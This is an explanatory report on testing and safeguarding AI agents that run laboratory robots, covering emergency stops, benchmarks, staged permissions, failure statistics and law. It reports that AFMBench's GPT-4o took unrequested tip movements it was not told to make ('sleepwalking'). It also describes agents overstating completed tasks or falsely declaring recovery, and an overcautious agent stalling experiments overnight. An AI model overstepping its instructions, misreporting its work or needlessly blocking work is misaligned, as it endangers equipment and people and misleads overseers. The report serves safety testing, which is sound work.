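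Even 90.83% accuracy would produce many false alarms, because most robot actions succeed. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions fail, and the model is equally accurate on successes and failures. It would catch about nine of the ten failures but also raise about 91 false alarms, so only one alarm in 11 would be genuine. Staff would have good reason to switch the model off. It might still be useful for deciding when to take a second measurement, as long as that measurement was quick and harmless.

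The trained model also suggested corrections to two robot-control programs. Their success rates rose in all eight comparisons, by 4 to 16 percentage points. The largest gain was in pouring, from 32% to 48%. Each rate comes from only 25 attempts, so a four-point gain is one extra success. All the tests were in simulation, and the researchers expect difficulties in real laboratories because they look different from the simulated ones.

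### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping a machine in response to a fault can create a new danger. VEX, which makes educational robots, gives the example of a car chassis hanging above workers. Cutting all power could drop it on them, so the machine should slow down under control and hold the load. In an electrical fire, it is better to cut the power immediately.

RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* describes how one robot applies two kinds of stop defined in an international standard. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. In a category 1 stop, the robot brakes under control and loses power after 300 milliseconds. A category 1 stop would usually be better for a laboratory robot carrying an open vessel, because a sudden loss of power might spill the contents. Agilent tells users to stay clear of the BenchCel until it stops moving, and its recovery instructions allow for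 plates that the robot dropped before or during the stop. A dropped plate could force everyone out of the room if it contained infectious material.

NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive* explains that an emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional hazards, and must start protective movements where necessary. For the vessel with the wrong reagent, a single command that cut all power could make the reaction hotter, so the emergency stop should turn off the heater but leave any cooling on. The stirrer should probably keep running too, since stirring helps heat reach the cooled walls.

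The laboratory has to choose a safe state for each device in advance, and the choice may depend on what the device is holding. It should put that choice into an interlock or a tested script, because an agent working out a safe response during an emergency might start from the same false belief that caused it.

Waiting can also do damage. QuEra's agent often paused for human confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night. The team lost only time, and preferred an overly cautious agent to a careless one. But Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company, warns that an error during an overnight cell-culture run could ruin the experiment and set a laboratory back by months.

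Automata lets Claude help a run continue when something goes wrong. In the company's demonstration, a robot arm could not find a rack of tubes. Claude used cameras to locate the rack in a centrifuge and proposed a fix. Automata's scheduling software assessed the proposal before carrying it out, the robot scanned the rack again, and a camera confirmed that the problem was gone. This is one demonstration by a company selling the product, but the arrangement is sensible because the scan could reveal that Claude had found the wrong rack. The same arrangement would be harder to justify with an unidentified liquid, because a wrong guess could start a reaction.

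Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Under the European rules that NIST describes, an emergency stop must stay in force until someone deliberately overrides it, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. Microsoft's safety rules also cover locking the power source in the off position, called lockout, when people enter a robot's area to clear a jam. Lockout keeps the arm from moving if an agent wrongly concludes from a camera image that the jam is gone and sends the next command while a technician's hand is still inside.

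## Testing an agent before it is given control

Interlocks and monitors limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but a laboratory also needs to know how often the agent makes them. It can find out by giving the agent tasks with known correct results before the agent controls anything dangerous.

### What a test has to show

The salt dilution is a simple test. The tester asks for 10 millilitres of salt water at 150 mM but leaves out the stock's concentration, so the agent has to read the label, look it up or ask. In some runs the tester also blocks the pump or leaves the bottle nearly empty. The agent passes if it makes the right solution, or if it stops and accurately explains why it could not. The tester checks the tube's contents with a scale and a conductivity probe rather than relying on the agent's report.

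*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends counting separately the tasks an agent attempted, completed, completed within the rules, and completed according to an outside check. A single success rate would hide most of the differences between these counts. For example, an agent that attempts 100 dilutions might report finishing 95 when the probe confirms only 85, and in five of those 85 it might have moved equipment that nobody had asked it to touch.

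The tester also needs the equipment's own log. *APEXA* (2026), which describes agents that process X-ray data, warns that a command can be lost between the agent and the tool without an error message. A tester who checks only the agent's stated result could then pass a measurement that never took place. The paper reviews earlier evaluations of instrument agents and reports that none of them check for this.

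### From hazard questions to safe plans

Written questions about hazards, such as those in LabSafety Bench, are the furthest from real work. *LABSHIELD* is a step closer because it has models plan tasks from pictures of a laboratory. Cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The 164 tasks range from a single grasp to work that requires moving around the laboratory.

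Each task has one of four danger levels. From lowest to highest, the robot may go ahead, must check its work, must stop and warn someone, or must refuse. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes, then identified the hazards and wrote a plan in their own words.

Multiple-choice scores were a poor predictor of safety scores on the written answers. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answered 73.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their written answers scored 41.7 and 51.2 out of 100 for safety. Trained people scored 92.0% on the multiple-choice questions and 87.3 on the written answers. The best model on the written answers, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7, and it may have had an advantage because it had helped generate the tasks. On tasks at the two highest danger levels, people underestimated the danger 5.5% of the time, while the best model on this measure, Gemini 3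 Pro, did so 22.9% of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the gap between the two kinds of test is more informative than the scores.

The results also show why a model shouldn't be the only judge of a plan. GPT-4o gave its own plans an average of 78.4 out of 100 for being workable and safe, but only 32.9% of them agreed with the experts' plans. It gave plans written by people an average of 88.4, and 85.4% of those agreed with the experts' plans. Some of GPT-4o's plans may have been safe alternatives that the experts hadn't thought of, but people could have found alternatives too, and their plans still usually agreed with the experts'.

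Attention maps show that the models focused on solid, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware, which may be one cause of the errors. An agent that overlooks a beaker can write a plan that would be sensible if the bench were clear.

### Agents that control simulated robots

A plan that seems safe when written down can still fail when a robot arm carries it out. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on 11 kinds of task in which each action changes what the agent sees next. The robot and laboratory tasks ran in simulation, although the abstract refers to real robot arms and sensors. In the biology laboratory, the agent had to pipette, dilute and measure using camera views, without access to the simulator's record of what each container held. The simulator could also introduce faults.

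GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 failed in different ways when they used two robot arms at once. GPT-6 used both arms at once in six cases and failed in two, both times because the arms got in each other's way. Opus 5 used both at once in nine cases and failed in five. In four of these, one arm did not hold or align an object properly while the other worked on it, and in the fifth the arms acted in the wrong order. With only 15 cases, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, software that blocks collisions would help with GPT-6's failures but not Opus 5's, so a laboratory can't assume that safeguards chosen for one model will suit another.

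Both models also misjudged accidents while building with toy bricks. In one case, a two-brick structure drifted about 21 millimetres, but GPT-6 treated this as minor settling and reused the old coordinates. In another, the supporting bricks had moved roughly 70 millimetres, but Opus 5 declared that it had recovered and kept planning to build at their old position. An agent that made the same mistake with a sample plate could dispense liquid onto the bench.

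Agents in a simulated home also had trouble with timing. They often scheduled an action correctly, but the device was not in the required state when the time came. Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in 8. A laboratory test should therefore check both that the agent scheduled a heater to switch off and that the heater switched off on time.

The results also depended on the harness, the software that runs a model's tools, keeps its notes and returns errors to it. The table shows scores out of 100 in the simulated biology laboratory. A dash means the researchers did not report that combination.

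| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 76.45 | 73.80 | – |
| Claude Code | – | – | 72.30 |
| Pi | 81.43 | 58.97 | 82.18 |
| Hermes | 85.21 | – | 77.86 |
| Factory Droid | 67.96 | – | 69.43 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 17 points higher with the best harness than with the worst. It also scored higher than the newer GPT-6 Astra with each of the two harnesses that ran both models. Each score comes from only 10 to 30 cases, so some of these differences may be noise. But they are large enough that a laboratory should test the specific combination of model and harness it plans to use, instead of relying on a published score for the model alone.

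### Separating planning errors from faulty hardware

When a robot drops something, the agent may have planned badly or the gripper may have slipped. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) separated these causes by comparing a language model with a fixed script on a task in which a simulated arm had to pick up a red block and put it in a marked zone. The language model was Llama-3, an old open-weight model, and the script knew the block's exact position. Each planned 75 attempts, with the same starting positions and faults.

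The faults included out-of-date position data, a slipping grip and an error that pushed the target out of the arm's reach. Overall, the script succeeded in 48 attempts (64%) and Llama-3 in 33 (44%). The whole difference came from 15 attempts that tested another fault, in which Joy corrupted the text of the plan. The validation software rejected all 15 of Llama-3's damaged plans. The script succeeded every time because it didn't send its plan as text, so this fault couldn't affect it.

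Those 15 attempts account for the entire gap. In the other 60, both planners succeeded on the same 33 (55%) and failed on the rest. The study therefore gives no evidence that the script planned better. Rejecting a damaged plan counted as a failure, although it was the safe response.

Joy's conclusion that the physical faults affected both planners equally holds for success rates but not for safety. When the target was out of reach, every attempt failed, but the script caused safety incidents only at the strongest setting, while Llama-3 also caused them at the weaker settings. These are very few incidents from one simple task, but they show why a tester should count dangerous events separately from failures.

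A laboratory could use the same method with the salt dilution, running a human-written script and the agent on the same robot with the same partly blocked tip. If both deliver too little liquid, the agent's plan is not the cause. The agent might still do better than the script by noticing the shortfall, or worse by reporting that the dilution succeeded.

### Tests on a real microscope

AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks on a real atomic force microscope, is closer to laboratory work than any simulation. The microscope scans a surface with a fine tip on a flexible arm called a cantilever. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 each task three times. The scores are now out of date, but few other studies have classified so many errors by agents on a real instrument.

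The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on 65% of tasks, where success meant completing the task in all three attempts. Of its 300 attempts, 29% ended in an error. Faulty code caused errors in 21.7% of attempts, and failure to follow instructions in 5.7%. In another 1.6%, it gave the task to the wrong specialised agent or chose the wrong tool. The other three models made errors in 52% to 67% of attempts.

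The failures to follow instructions were the most worrying. In one case, Mandal and colleagues told GPT-4o only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip in ways that could have damaged the instrument. They call such unrequested actions "sleepwalking". Some of these runs still ended with a correct result, so a tester who checked only the answer would have passed them. If the 5.7% rate is typical, an agent running 50 tasks a day would depart from its instructions in about three of them.

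The study also found that skill at answering questions did not predict skill at operating the microscope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had consistently beaten the other models in earlier tests of materials knowledge, but it did much worse than GPT-4o at the microscope. Its main error, made in 28.3% of attempts, was confusing the agent that controlled the microscope with the one that analysed the data. The researchers tried Claude with different connecting software and got similar results. One reversal among four models is limited evidence for a general rule, but LABSHIELD found a similar mismatch across many more models.

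The team tried to protect the microscope by withholding the documentation for critical operations, such as laser alignment. This would make mistakes less likely, but a model might still issue a command that it learned in training or guessed. Blocking those commands in the control software would be safer.

*APEXA* points out that AFMBench also has no systematic way of classifying errors by their consequences. A crashed tip and a harmless coding error each count as one failure. A laboratory could correct this by deciding before the test which errors are merely inconvenient and which should end the trial immediately.

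The Boston College microscope runs suggest that agents have improved since then, but no AFMBench scores appear to be available for the leading models of late 2026. A laboratory that wants to know how a current model will behave on its own microscope has to run the test itself.

### Widening an agent's permissions in stages

A laboratory can test an agent in stages, starting where its errors would do little harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends beginning with simulated or recorded data, including unusual cases. The agent then operates real equipment with inert materials, under strict limits and with independent measurements. Next, experts supervise the agent as it carries out set procedures, with the conditions for stopping written down beforehand. After that, testers introduce faults, conflicting sensor readings and poor calibration. The agent should work unattended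 for longer, use more devices or choose more of its own experiments only after these tests.

This is a reasonable plan, but nobody seems to have tested whether the whole sequence prevents accidents. The evidence supports individual steps.

In PRISM, simulated collisions exposed the commands that would have driven plates into closed machines. Testers can also replay old measurements. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* did this with the agent and software checks from the real campaign, and in all 23 replayed campaigns, the agent never named a mixture as the best unless it had measured it. Replays are inexpensive and repeatable, but they can return only results already collected, so they can't show what would happen if the agent injected the wrong liquid.

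Tests with real but harmless liquids expose problems that a simulation leaves out, such as the poor mixing in Google's dye dilution. It would make sense to introduce faults at this stage, earlier than the review suggests, because a blocked pump does little harm when it is pumping salt water. Water is an imperfect substitute for some reagents, though, so a robot that handles it perfectly may still have trouble with a protein solution that foams.

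In this stage, a supervisor approves every action before the agent carries it out. The microscope agent at Boston College started this way. The stage records what the agent would have done alone. If the supervisor has to correct two of 100 actions, the laboratory should count two failures, even though no harm resulted. The supervisor may miss other errors, so this stage works best with short runs and few distractions.

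The Toronto campaign shows that an agent can work for hours within limits that a person approved once. It is weaker evidence for giving an agent control of a synthesis, because the agent only took measurements. The researchers also hadn't tested whether a specified warning sign would pause the campaign until a person decided what to do. A laboratory should watch this pause work in a test before leaving the agent alone overnight.

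It is better to widen an agent's permissions one at a time. If a laboratory gives an agent a new instrument, a hazardous reagent and a night without supervision all at once, staff will struggle to tell which change caused a problem. When the agent moves from salt water to acid, staff should also go back to approving every action for the first few runs and use small quantities.

### When to test again

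A test result applies only to the system that was tested. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) says that AI feedback on research papers should be recalibrated after a change to the model, the prompt, the sources the model searches or the subject, because any of these can alter its accuracy. Such changes matter at least as much when an agent controls the movement of laboratory equipment.

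A new model is the most obvious reason to repeat a test, since newer models sometimes do worse. A laboratory that uses a model over the internet should record the exact version and find out whether the supplier can change it without notice. Any backup model needs its own test.

Changes to an agent's instructions can also affect its safety and performance. *LABSHIELD* reports that the safety scores of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet fell substantially when the explicit safety rules were removed from their instructions. Mandal and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed anything from part of an experiment to all of it, depending on how they worded the request, and that detailed instructions worked better. A researcher who shortens a long prompt to save money could therefore remove a safeguard without realising it.

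An agent should also be tested when the lab gets new equipment, even if the equipment seems minor. Lower-resolution images made the LABSHIELD models miss hazard symbols and transparent glassware, so replacing a camera could change what an agent detects. Unfamiliar surroundings may also affect performance, as they did for LabRobFail's failure detector. A new reagent can change both the chance of an error and how much harm the error does. It may be thicker, foam more easily or be invisible to the camera, and it may burn someone if it spills.

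Repeating every stage after every change would be impractical. A laboratory could instead keep its old test tasks, add one for each mistake it discovers, and rerun them automatically in simulation. Those tests and a few runs with water might be enough after a small edit to the prompt, but switching to a different model or introducing a hazardous reagent would justify going back to supervised runs.

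### What a clean record proves

The calculation for hours without an injury also works for test runs. If an agent fails in a proportion *p* of runs, its chance of completing *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives a simple rule:

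*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A laboratory that does 50 runs a day could still have a failure every two days on average. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 runs without a failure, which would take 600 days at that pace. A single failure in the first 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

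Small tests are much less able to rule out frequent errors. Both planners in *Alpha* succeeded in all ten attempts without faults, but Joy calculates that their true success rate could still be as low as 72%. The 23 replayed campaigns in Toronto don't rule out an agent that names an unmeasured mixture as the best about 12% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, and laboratory runs often aren't. The 300 runs might be ten protocols repeated 30 times each. If the agent either understands a protocol or doesn't, the repeats add little, so the test is closer to ten runs than 300 and the bound is about 26% of protocols. The cloning tests suggest this concern is realistic, since GPT-6 Astra failed some tasks on all ten attempts. Varying the protocols, volumes and starting conditions would give a laboratory more information than repeating one successful run.

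Repeating a test until the agent passes can also mislead testers. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time, and passing a test requires 300 runs without a failure. If the laboratory changes the agent after each failed test but the changes don't help, the agent still has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. The laboratory should keep and report the failed tests along with the one the agent passed.

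Rare, severe failures are even harder to detect by testing. If an agent causes an injury once in 100,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has a 0.3% chance of producing one. At 50 runs a day, one laboratory would average an injury about every five and a half years, but 100 such laboratories would average about 18 a year in total. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes the same point about the early chemistry agents, which were demonstrated too few times to show how often rare hazards occur.

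A laboratory can learn more from fewer runs by introducing faults deliberately. If a pump blocks once in 1,000 runs, the laboratory would need about 100,000 ordinary runs to see how the agent handles 100 blockages. It could instead block the pump 100 times with salt water. This tests only the agent's response to faults that somebody thought of, but those include many of the likely ones.

Testing the safeguards separately also helps. If the agent sends a dangerous command in at most 1% of runs, and an interlock fails to block at most one such command in 1,000, then a dangerous command gets through at most about once in 100,000 runs. Showing that the interlock is this reliable would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, which a laboratory could automate if the interlock is a software limit. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and they may not be if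 an agent helped to set the limit.

These figures apply only to the conditions of the test. If the laboratory tested the agent with fresh tips, clean sensors and full bottles, the 1% bound doesn't cover a worn pump or a mislabelled stock. The laboratory should keep counting failures after the agent starts work, and withdraw its permissions if failures become more common than expected from the test.

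### What the law requires

Neither the EU's machinery rules nor the main US laboratory safety standard requires a language-model agent to pass a specific test before it operates equipment. Both impose general duties that could lead a laboratory to test the agent.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. It mainly concerns manufacturers, who must assess a machine's risks and show that it meets the safety requirements. The assessment must consider hazards from behaviour the machine is designed to develop after sale. An outside body must also take part when self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. This last requirement may not apply to an agent that plans experiments behind a conventional interlock, because the interlock performs the safety function.

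The Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and intended for temporary use in a laboratory. A commercial liquid handler would normally be covered, while a rig that researchers built for one project might not be. A laboratory can take on a manufacturer's duties if it modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and the change creates a hazard that requires new protective devices. Connecting an agent to a robot arm could conceivably be such a change, depending on the installation.

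Standards for industrial robots, such as ISO 10218, cover a robot's design and installation, including guards and stop functions. Following them makes a bad command less dangerous but doesn't show how often an agent will send one.

OSHA's laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, applies to US laboratories that use hazardous chemicals. It dates from 1990 and doesn't mention AI agents. Employers must train workers before assignments that involve new kinds of exposure. They must also have a written chemical hygiene plan that specifies which operations need their approval in advance. The standard leaves employers to decide whether to include experiments run by an agent among those operations, and whether to ask for test results before approving them.
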